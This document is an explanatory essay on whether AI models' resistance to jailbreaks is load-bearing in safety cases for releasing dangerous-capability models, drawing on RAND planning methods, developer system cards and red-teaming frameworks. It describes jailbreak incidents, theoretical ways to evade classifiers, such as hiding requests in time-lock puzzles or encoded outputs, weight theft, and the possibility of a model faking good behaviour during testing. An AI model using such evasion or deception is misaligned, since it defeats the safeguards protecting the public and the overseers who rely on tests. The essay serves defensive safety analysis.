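# Jailbreak Resistance as a Load-Bearing Assumption in AI Safety Cases

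## What is a load-bearing assumption in an AI safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical works must write one before a regulator will license them, and in 2024 several groups of researchers began working out what one would look like for the most capable AI models. Such a model might know enough biology to help an untrained person make a weapon. A developer who wants to release it has to argue that malicious users will not get that help because the model's safeguards are hard to bypass. If the safeguards are easy to bypass, the argument fails. Their resistance to bypass is therefore a load-bearing assumption, meaning one whose failure would overturn the conclusion or force a change of plan.

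### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In the paper's illustrative sketch, risk is unacceptable if the model has a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument splits the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and the evidence (test results, expert judgement, records of company procedures) supports those claims. The scope lists the conditions under which the case holds: how the developer built the system, who can use it and in what way, how long the case stays valid, and what the developer assumes. The developer bears the burden of proof, since a reviewer starts by presuming the system is unsafe.

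Buhl and colleagues give "a safeguard being resistant to jailbreaking" as an example of something a developer might take for granted. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from helping with serious harm. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they add external safeguards such as identity checks, account bans and safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block requests or outputs they judge dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail to block what they were built to block. Developers use red teams, which are people or programs that try to get past the safeguards, to find jailbreaks before attackers do.

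Critics think safety cases give a false sense of assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work. But because the reasoning in a safety case is written out, a reader can see what happens to the conclusion if a particular safeguard stops working.

### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

How much a jailbreak matters depends on the argument the developer has made. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot do the harm, "even absent any safeguards", in the words of Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. In a safeguards argument, the developer concedes that the model could do it and claims that the safeguards prevent it. Take an imaginary attack that calls for a difficult laboratory procedure. The inability argument goes:

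1. A novice cannot carry out the attack without expert guidance on the procedure.
2. The model cannot give that guidance, even with its safeguards off.
3. So releasing the model does not make the attack more likely.

And the safeguards argument:

1. A novice cannot carry out the attack without expert guidance on the procedure.
2. The model can give that guidance, but its safeguards keep novices from getting it.
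3. So releasing the model makes the attack hardly more likely.

Suppose somebody posts a jailbreak online that defeats every safeguard. Anyone who uses it has, in effect, the model without safeguards. This doesn't affect the inability argument, which concludes that attackers would get nowhere even with that access. Jailbreak resistance was never load-bearing in that argument. The safeguards argument fails at once, and the people making it have already accepted that the model can supply what the attackers lacked.

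The same distinction applies to test results. In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, a version of its models that browses the web and writes reports. Before the release, it tested the model with and without safeguards on long questions about making biological threats. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* reports that the model without safeguards (and without web access) scored above 20% in every category of question, while the safeguarded model refused and scored 0% on the physical steps. Only the score without safeguards can support an inability argument, because the 0% measures refusal, which a jailbreak removes.

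Inability arguments still rest on risky assumptions. The developer has to assume that the tests drew out everything the model can do, and OpenAI described its results as a lower bound because better prompting or further training might bring out more. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) add in *Safety Cases* that the model must stay incapable as people modify it after release, and that the red team must be about as good as real attackers at thinking up routes to harm. These assumptions can also fail, but they concern what the model is able to do, not whether its safeguards hold.

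Clymer and colleagues distinguish inability from "control" (measures around the system prevent harm), "trustworthiness" (the system could do harm but reliably behaves as intended) and "deference" (credible AI advisers vouch for the system). A safeguards argument against misuse does not fit neatly into one category, because a classifier is a control measure while trained refusal is part of the model's own behaviour. They mention robustness to jailbreaks under trustworthiness. They expected developers to rely first on inability, then control, then trustworthiness and finally deference as models grew more powerful.

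As late as November 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers relied largely on inability arguments. Buhl and colleagues had already explained that these arguments would stop working if capabilities kept growing, because models would eventually cross the thresholds that developers have set for dangerous abilities. After that, a developer has to argue that nobody will manage to use those abilities to cause a catastrophe.

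### Where the term comes from

"Load-bearing" came into AI safety from ordinary English, but it has an exact meaning in assumption-based planning, a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. The Army was trying to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead and could not predict the world it would face. Planners using the method start with an existing plan and identify what it takes for granted. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption "important" if "its negation would lead to significant changes" in an organisation's current operations or plans. Planners can therefore test an assumption by supposing it is false and asking whether the plan would have to change.

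The negation test can give results that seem wrong at first. The Army assumed it would fight alongside the forces of other nations, and it had spent a great deal of energy and money preparing to do so. But its operations would stay the same if it sometimes had to fight alone, so the assumption was not important in RAND's sense. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the Army's whole concept would be much weaker if they weren't.

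Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions under that concept, 15 that the planners had stated and eight that they had left implicit. Of the nine that the RAND team printed as samples, only the implicit ones arguably passed the negation test. This is a small sample from one plan, but it is a reason to look for unstated assumptions.

Dewar's later book, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), replaced "important" with "load-bearing". The newer word suits the idea better because fighting alongside allies was important to the Army in the ordinary sense, but the plan did not depend on it.

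A planner needs to know whether an assumption is vulnerable as well as whether it is load-bearing. The 1993 definition calls an assumption vulnerable if a plausible event would make it fail within the planning horizon, the furthest date the plan considers. Without a horizon, every assumption is vulnerable, because anything can change given enough time. For an AI model, the natural horizon is the life of the deployment or the period for which the safety case is valid. It is much easier to defend a claim that safeguards will hold until next month than that they will hold for two years.

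Whether an assumption is load-bearing is independent of how vulnerable it is. Dewar uses the example of a plan for dinner at a restaurant. The assumption that the companion is free that evening is load-bearing whoever the companion is, but it is far more vulnerable on a first date than on a spouse's birthday. The table shows the remaining combinations alongside a safety case for a model that has dangerous capabilities and runs behind safeguards on the developer's own servers.

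| | Dinner for two on Friday | Safety case that relies on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Load-bearing and vulnerable | Your first date will be free that evening | Novices will not find a cheap way to jailbreak the model |
| Load-bearing, hardly vulnerable | Your spouse will be free on their own birthday | Ordinary users have no switch that turns the classifier off |
| Vulnerable, not load-bearing | There will be a parking space by the door | The model will never give out the formula of a well-known nerve agent |
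| Neither | The restaurant will have salt | The model will still be able to translate French |

The nerve-agent example comes from *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic's 2025 announcement of new safeguards to stop its Claude models from helping with weapons. Anthropic explained that the safeguards do not aim to protect commonly available single facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. A user who coaxes that formula out of the model has found a gap in its refusals but has not weakened the safety case. The assumption about the classifier switch is reliable only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could run it without a classifier. Protection against theft is therefore a separate, less reliable load-bearing assumption.

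Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable are the most likely to produce unpleasant surprises. The rest of Dewar's method addresses them with signposts that show when an assumption is failing, shaping actions to strengthen it, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

A change of plan can make an assumption load-bearing without making it any more or less likely to fail, because its vulnerability depends on the world rather than the plan. Jailbreak resistance is an example. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic recalled that when it first committed to stronger safeguards, universal jailbreaks (single methods that unblock a wide range of harmful requests) were widely accessible and almost anyone could use them. The assumption that models resisted jailbreaks would have been plainly wrong then, but developers' arguments for release didn't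 depend on it, because they were based on the models' inability to cause serious harm.

### The shift to safeguards in 2025

That changed within about six months. The deep research release of February 2025 still followed the older pattern. OpenAI rated the model a medium risk in biology because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. But OpenAI also wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, which would cross its threshold for high risk, and that it expected them to cross it soon.

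Anthropic was the first to change its argument, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is a stricter tier of protections in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model requires ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before, and that Anthropic could no longer rule out that it needed the stronger protections.

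The safety case now depends on how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. Anthropic expected that a non-expert would need substantial guidance to build such a weapon, with dozens of questions spread over weeks or months. An attacker would therefore need a jailbreak that works repeatedly across the whole subject without making the answers worse. Anthropic set out to make such jailbreaks hard to produce, detect them, and quickly fix the weaknesses they exploit.

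The negation test shows that this assumption is load-bearing. If reliable jailbreaks are easy to obtain and last for months, a model that may be able to guide a novice is available to any novice who wants it, and the release plan would have to change. Anthropic expected people to discover new jailbreaks, and it acknowledged that its safeguards offered weaker protection against attacks that require only a small amount of guidance.

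In the same month, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that safeguards "might soon become load bearing" for safe deployment. They cited warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic about models close to the thresholds, as well as the ASL-3 release, for which safeguards were already load bearing. Their example supposes that the developer's own tests have confirmed that the model, without safeguards, would give meaningful help towards some large-scale harm. This rules out an argument from inability, so the developer can only argue that the safeguards reduce the actual risk to the level of a less capable model.

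OpenAI made the same move in July with ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a web browser and run code. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI said it would treat the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry and activate the matching safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It took the same precaution in August with the reasoning model in the *GPT-5* system card.

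Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, wrote in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* (2025) that the July release was the first time OpenAI's safeguards were load-bearing. He thought the shakiest assumption in the company's case was that users could not persistently jailbreak the system. A month later, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), he counted four developers whose safeguards were load-bearing for biology, as Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 had joined the models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI had given decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, while Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about how its safeguards worked.

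In these precautionary cases, the developer does not know whether jailbreak resistance is load-bearing. It mattered for Opus 4 only if the model could help a novice, in which case the safety case rested almost entirely on it. Anthropic did not know whether the model could. It kept open the option of removing the ASL-3 protections if further testing put the model below the threshold, as one would expect of a company that regards safeguards as a substitute for proof of inability. Until such proof exists, it is sensible to treat the assumption as load-bearing, because the developer has nothing else to rely on.

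A developer can also make the opposite mistake and keep arguing that its model lacks a dangerous capability after the model has gained it. Stein-Perlman suspected that OpenAI did this with o3, which it released in April 2025 without the High-capability safeguards. The model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and he complained that OpenAI had never explained why this did not amount to meaningful help for a novice. His suspicion remains unproven, because good answers to written questions do not prove that a beginner could succeed in the lab. But if he was right, o3's resistance to jailbreaks was already load-bearing when it was released, even though OpenAI's official safety argument did not include it.

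## What does "resistant to jailbreaks" claim?

A developer who calls a model resistant to jailbreaks could be making any of five claims. From strongest to weakest, they are:

1. No jailbreak exists.
2. No universal jailbreak exists, although narrow ones may.
3. Nobody has found a universal jailbreak after a stated amount of searching.
4. Finding one costs more than attackers will pay.
5. If attackers do find one, the developer will detect it and close it before it leads to serious harm.

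Claude Fable 5 is a useful example because Anthropic made some of these claims about it and openly declined to make others. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier triggers, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Anthropic also gave a few vetted organisations the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, so only the safeguards separate the public version from one that Anthropic would not offer to everyone.

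Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an outside bug bounty, which pays people to find flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. In the same announcement, Anthropic conceded that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is "likely impossible". Its goal was to make any that remained so slow and costly that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. Anthropic therefore gave up the two strongest claims on launch day. Its case for release relies on making jailbreaks costly and detecting them, and the bug bounty result is evidence for that case.

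### No jailbreak exists

A single working jailbreak refutes this claim, and somebody found one for Fable 5 within three days. Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report led the US government to impose export controls, and the model was offline until 1 July. A safety case that assumed there were no jailbreaks would have failed at that point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this bypass released nothing dangerous, because every model the company tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

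If the claim were true, it would rule out all misuse through prompting. But developers could never establish it by testing, because they can't test every possible prompt.

People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that Fable 5 was "liberated" and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, and that the classifiers, which run separately, were still working. The company also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. By Anthropic's standard, a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards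 and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon.

That standard makes sense for a safety case about catastrophes, which doesn't depend on keeping textbook chemistry secret. But trained refusal is a safeguard too, and most people would say that someone who talks a model out of refusing has jailbroken it. The stricter standard also requires someone to judge how dangerous an answer is before deciding whether a jailbreak has happened. The developer is usually best placed to judge weapons-related answers, but it has an interest in the result.

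### Where the classifiers draw the line

Whether a bypass matters depends on what the safeguards were there to block. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use** helps attackers far more than defenders. Writing ransomware and sabotaging a power supply are examples.
- **High-risk dual use** is everyday work for security professionals that criminals also do, such as developing exploits.
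- **Low-risk dual use** tends towards defence, such as looking for vulnerabilities that other models can already find.
- **Benign use** includes debugging and installing patches.

The company wants Fable 5's classifiers to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk categories and to leave benign requests alone.

Requests can be arranged on a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with a classifier blocking everything past a boundary. If the boundary sat exactly where the worrying requests begin, any small error would let one through. Anthropic therefore places the boundary some way into harmless territory and calls the strip in between the "safety margin". The classifier blocks requests in this margin even though they are probably benign. The margin covers a large share of low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any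 earlier launch.

The margin protects against some jailbreaks as well as honest mistakes. If a trick makes every request look slightly more innocent than it is, the requests that get through will mostly come from the margin, while the harmful ones stay blocked. Anthropic thinks this is what happened with the Amazon bypass. A wide margin helps much less against a disguise that makes a plainly harmful request look plainly harmless, because such a request lands on the permitted side wherever the boundary is. Only testing can show how hard such a disguise is to find.

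The margin makes the model less useful to legitimate users. At launch the classifiers triggered and switched users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both justified and mistaken blocks. The effect was uneven across fields. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. An update in August cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday questions about health and education. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for their research. The new classifier introduced in response to the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more of programmers' harmless coding and debugging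 requests.

A developer can make a model more resistant to jailbreaks by blocking more requests, and a model that answers nothing has no jailbreaks. A claim of resistance therefore means little unless the developer also states how many harmless requests are blocked. The claim also applies only to a particular version of the classifier. After the August update, Anthropic checked that the retrained biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but outside testers had attacked an earlier version before the launch.

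What counts as harmful can change even when the classifier doesn't. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. As those other models improve, fewer vulnerabilities meet that description. A bypass that would have been serious in June could therefore be trivial by December, even if Fable 5 gave the same answer both times.

### No universal jailbreak exists

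Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how far beyond the boundary they reach.

| Kind of jailbreak | What gets through | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests in the safety margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones | Little or nothing |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | Help with one part of an attack |
| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | Something close to the model without safeguards |

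Universal jailbreaks matter most because a serious attack usually has many steps. Someone who needs help with 12 steps would have to find up to 12 narrow jailbreaks, but only one universal jailbreak, and each search gives the developer another chance to notice. If no universal jailbreak existed, a beginner who needed help with every step would have a very hard time. An expert stuck on a single step might need only one narrow jailbreak, so the claim that no universal jailbreak exists is much weaker support for safety against experts.

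A single universal jailbreak would refute the claim, but whether a jailbreak counts as universal depends on the definition. In the launch announcement, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". Three weeks later, it described one as unblocking "a wide range of harmful behaviors". A method that worked for most cyberattack requests and failed for the rest would be universal under the later definition but arguably not under the earlier one. A yes-or-no claim also leaves out partial success. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during brief testing before the launch. No universal jailbreak had been found, but that progress is a reason to doubt that none exists.

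### Could any safeguard be perfect?

Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, and compared this to software, which is never free of vulnerabilities. Several groups of theorists have proved similar results, but how much these matter for a real safety case depends on the conditions under which they hold.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied the model's own trained behaviour, with no classifier around it. They treat the model's distribution over possible texts, P, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

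P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before anyone types a prompt. Alignment training makes it small. But the text of a prompt works like evidence about which component is speaking. A sentence that P₋ would be far more likely to produce than P₊ shifts the weight towards P₋. Suppose that each such sentence favours P₋ by at least β on average, measured on a logarithmic scale, so that it multiplies the odds by roughly e^β. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is then a prompt of length

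(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences after which the model behaves no better than its ill-behaved component, give or take ε on a scale from −1 to +1.

Because the formula is logarithmic in α, training that makes the ill-behaved component much rarer only slightly increases the number of sentences needed. With α at one in 66 million, β at 5 and ε at 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences are enough. These values of α and β are within the ranges that the team estimated for the open LLaMA models. If further training made the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer, the result would rise to 5.7, or six sentences. When the team tested the chat version of Llama 2 13B, its behaviour deteriorated after a similarly small number of sentences.

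The theorem does not apply if training removes the behaviour entirely, because α is then zero. It also requires the two components to remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. "Behaviour" here means the score of the model's next sentence, and the team's experiments tested attitudes such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. Getting a model to sound willing to help with harm does not establish that it will provide weeks of accurate laboratory guidance.

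The theorem also doesn't cover classifiers. The closest case Wolf and colleagues consider is a system that generates n answers and releases the best-behaved one. This lengthens the required prompt by only (log n)/β sentences, or about one and a half sentences for a thousand answers and a β of 5. But such a system always releases an answer, even when all of them are bad, whereas a classifier can block them all.

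Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, studied filters that judge text by its meaning. They drew on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has some property, such as being malicious. No filter could therefore correctly judge every program that a model might write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but they point to malware detection as a sign that the problem is hard on real computers too.

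Their other impossibility proof covers texts of limited length. It assumes that a forbidden text is still forbidden when written in a code the user can decode, and that the model can write in any code the user describes. A filter that checks only the output, without information about which codes the user can decode, can never rule out that an innocent-looking text encodes a forbidden one, so to be consistent it must block everything or allow everything.

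This conclusion depends heavily on what the filter can see. Glukhov and colleagues note that the strict result does not apply to a filter that considers the user's requests together with the outputs, and that they did not study methods that inspect the model's internal workings. Fable 5's classifiers check requests as well as outputs. The result also depends on defining forbidden outputs by what the reader can decode from them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) contrasts this with a policy that forbids a fixed set of texts. A filter could enforce a finite list of texts exactly, but no such list could cover every way of explaining how to make a weapon. When no filter can enforce a policy exactly, the paper recommends writing the policy on the assumption that the filter will make errors. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to reach a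 similar conclusion about the incompleteness of guardrails.

Glukhov and colleagues also raise a more practical problem. A user can ask for several harmless things in separate conversations and combine the answers into something harmful. A filter that judges one answer at a time cannot detect this. However, the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. Novices often lack this knowledge, so the problem is more serious for a safety case about experts.

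*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) contains the result that bears most directly on safety classifiers. A classifier has to use less computation than the model it protects, or the developer could hardly afford to run it on every request. The proof exploits this difference with time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to open. Opening the standard example requires squaring a number a huge number of times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two secret primes. Whoever chose the primes has a shortcut, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help.

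A harmful request can be hidden in a time-lock puzzle, which a model with enough computing time could open but a much faster filter could not. Ball and colleagues show how to make a prompt containing such a puzzle look just like an ordinary one to the filter. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for it such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard to open as cryptographers believe.

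Ball and colleagues prove that a vulnerable model exists by constructing one that looks for these puzzles, opens them and obeys what it finds. They admit that its behaviour may be contrived, and they did not show that any deployed model can be attacked in this way. They defend the result as a warning, since weaknesses that looked artificial in cryptography have later led to real attacks. They also prove stronger versions that hold even when the filter uses far more computing time, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key.

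Their conclusion concerns filters without access to the model's internals. Anthropic has built at least one system with that access. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a lightweight probe that reads Claude's internal activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier, which adds about 1% to the compute required. The proof therefore doesn't cover this system, though it may still be breakable.

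Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which applies even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. Their construction hides the harm in an output so that no efficient computation can detect it. This could describe a business plan with bad consequences that nobody can foresee, but it fits weapons instructions for a novice poorly, because the novice has to be able to read and follow them.

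None of these theorems measures how much work a jailbreak takes. Suppose testers can break one system in ten minutes and another only after ten thousand hours. An impossibility proof applies equally to both because both are imperfect, but they would support very different safety cases. Even the formula from Wolf and colleagues gives the length of a prompt, not the work needed to find it. *The Defense Trilemma*, an April 2026 paper on the limits of one class of protective wrappers, states that its results do not make defence futile and should lead to better designs.

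### Effort, cost and time

A developer can establish "nobody has found a universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" outright, because it is a claim about the past. A critic could refute it only by showing that somebody did find one or that the testers did less work than reported. But the claim does not by itself show that the model is safe, because attackers will search after the testing ends. It is useful as evidence of how much effort a jailbreak takes. A thousand hours is about half a year of full-time work for one person, or one hour each from a thousand curious users.

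The claim that a jailbreak costs more than attackers will pay depends on the attackers as much as on the safeguards. A cheap jailbreak would refute it, and so would an attacker with more money than the developer expected. Anthropic expects people who could profit from cyberattacks to be motivated to get around its safeguards, and it also worries about state weapons programmes, which have large budgets. A price of $50,000 would stop nearly all amateurs but hardly any governments. The price can also collapse overnight, because anyone who pays for a jailbreak can publish the method for others to use for free.

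The claim that the developer will close a jailbreak in time could be true even if jailbreaks were easy to find, provided the developer was fast enough. It is false if a jailbreak stays open long enough for someone to do serious harm with it. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days to look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. It had a new classifier ready within 18 days of the export-control order, but the model was offline then, so attackers could not use it.

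How quickly a developer must catch a jailbreak depends on the harm it could enable. Anthropic's goal of catching jailbreaks before people use them "at scale" comes from its discussion of cybersecurity, where many attacks together might cause much of the damage. With a biological weapon, one successful user could be enough to cause the harm, so the developer would have to catch the first serious attempt while it was under way.

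In December 2026 the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported a security researcher's claim that a bypass of Anthropic's chatbots still worked and that the company was not answering emails about it (*Anthropic*, 2026). The researcher had described several bypasses in July with colleagues from CERT, a security group at the US Software Engineering Institute. This is one person's account, and a bypass that reaches only the safety margin can stay open for months without much danger. But if this one gives access to harmful help and has been open since July, it counts against the claim that the developer closes jailbreaks in time.

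## What else must be true for misuse risk to be low?

A model that resists jailbreaks can still help someone cause a catastrophe if a thief copies its weights or if the developer tested it with questions about the wrong weapon. A safety case that relies on jailbreak resistance therefore needs other assumptions too, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., May 2025) lays out most of them. It describes a hypothetical developer that keeps a dangerous model on its own servers and protects it with refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and account bans. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, buys jailbreaks on black markets once they are cheap enough for an amateur, and retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours to block the jailbreaks it knows about.

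### The claims from top to bottom

In plain words, the developer argues:

- C0: The model does not raise the risk of a certain class of harm above a set threshold.
  - C1: The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one particular pathway.
  - C2: It will not do so along that pathway, provided the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures.
    - C2.1: The developer will fix or restrict the model within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the threshold.
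    - C2.2: The developer's tests give an upper limit on the risk a month ahead.
    - C2.3: That upper limit is below the threshold.
  - C3: The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is available.

The threshold in C0 is an amount of expected harm, such as a number of deaths per year. The three parts of C2 together serve as an early warning system. If the developer can forecast the risk a month ahead and needs no more than a month to respond, it can act before the risk crosses the threshold.

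Jailbreak resistance falls under C2.2. A red team tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long this takes. An "uplift model" (a set of equations for the extra risk from releasing the AI model) then converts those hours into expected harm. The result can be wrong even if the developer measured the hours perfectly, because it also depends on assumptions about who the attackers are, what they ask for and how the rest of the system behaves. One can test how much the result depends on each assumption by supposing it is false, as in RAND's negation test.

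Because of C1, the developer studies only one pathway and one kind of attacker, a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The evidence for C1 is expert judgement about the results of dangerous-capability tests. If the experts are wrong and the model also gives valuable help to trained biologists, the red team's results would be a poor guide to the danger, because a biologist might need only one or two answers. C0 could then be false even with every safeguard working as intended. This worry is realistic, since OpenAI rated deep research a medium risk because it could help experts.

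The test requests must also resemble what real attackers would ask. Specialists in the threat write the requests, and their judgement is the only evidence of this resemblance. If real requests look more like ordinary science than the test requests do, attackers will get answers faster than the red team did. The problem is worse in fields like hacking, where there are too many routes to harm to cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing with tasks that are unusually easy to get answered or close to harmless work. If people can't jailbreak the model for those tasks, they probably can't for harder ones either, though the developer would need evidence for that too.

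The developer must also test safeguards that are no stronger than the ones it deploys. In the example, both systems retrain every 24 hours, and the only difference is that the tested system also retrains whenever a red teamer has got three requests answered. This seems to favour the developer, because testers lose a working jailbreak sooner than real attackers would. Clymer and colleagues justify the difference with an expert judgement that a novice can't make use of more than three answers a day. But someone who found a jailbreak in the morning could ask 50 questions before the next retraining and work through the answers over the following weeks. If that would help the attacker, the test makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

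Tests and deployments can differ in many more ways. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, lists payment, usage limits and available tools among the conditions that affect what testers find. Many developers therefore give testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, according to the Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025).

The red teamers have to be at least as able as the attackers. The hypothetical developer hires people with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them large sums for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. The testers can start with the easiest requests and resubmit an answer until it scores well enough, which real attackers can't do. These conditions make the test suitably cautious, but the claim is weak because it compares testers and novices "on average". Attackers can share what they find, so one gifted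 outsider who posts a jailbreak online equips thousands of novices who could not have found it themselves. The red team therefore has to keep up with the most skilled attacker who publishes jailbreaks. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues have the red team continue after release and search social media and black markets as a novice would.

None of these results would carry over if the model behaved differently in tests than in use. A model might refuse during testing and then help real attackers, either because someone had tampered with its training data or because it was hiding goals of its own. Clymer and colleagues think both are implausible here, because nobody in a position to tamper with the data has an obvious motive to help amateurs make pathogens, and hidden goals would probably not lead a model to help them either. They also argue that language models did not seem able to fake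 good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. This argument depends on what models could do in early 2025, so a developer would have to justify it again for each stronger model.

The developer tests account bans separately. In the main test, red teamers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their score whenever it would have banned them. A second red team determines how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Some methods of getting past the checks are illegal, so the testers can't try them and experts have to estimate how well they work. If the experts underestimate how well these methods work, the risk estimate will be too low. But the conclusion changes only if bans were providing a large part of the delay, so this assumption matters less than the others.

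The uplift model is a bigger source of doubt. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and concede that some of its assumptions are false. They argue that a developer can choose all the assumptions cautiously enough that the errors overstate the risk. The evidence for this is also expert judgement.

Finally, the developer has to act in time. The evidence for C2.1 is a set of written procedures, which amount to a promise. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month response time arbitrarily and checked it with a simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if such a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave this as an open problem.

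### Stolen weights and unprotected access

C3 has the least support of the main claims. Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's commitments and a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. Theft of the weights would defeat this claim, even though the case is about novices. A lone novice with $30,000 would struggle to steal the weights, but a government or a criminal group might succeed, and anyone who then obtained a copy, including a novice, could use it.

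The developer also assumes that the safeguards cover every way of accessing the model. In practice, developers often maintain several versions. The Frontier Model Forum describes a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, which a developer might offer to verified vaccine researchers. It recommends strict identity checks and good security for such users, because attackers could otherwise reach the less protected version through them.

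In April 2026, a small group gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. The group got in on the day the model was announced by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak at another company, according to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that its core systems were affected. The group didn't need a jailbreak to get in, so red teaming against jailbreaks would not have revealed the problem.

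The table applies the negation test to each assumption. The last column rates vulnerability in RAND's sense.

| Assumption | What follows if it is false | How vulnerable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pathway studied could cause unacceptable harm | The developer has measured the wrong danger | High where there are many routes to harm, as in hacking |
| The test requests resemble real ones | Attackers may get answers faster than the testers did | Moderate, with only expert judgement behind it |
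| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones | The developer has measured the resistance of a different system | Moderate, because developers keep changing their safeguards |
| Red teamers are at least as able as attackers | A jailbreak costs less than the developer thinks | High after release, when many more people search and share |
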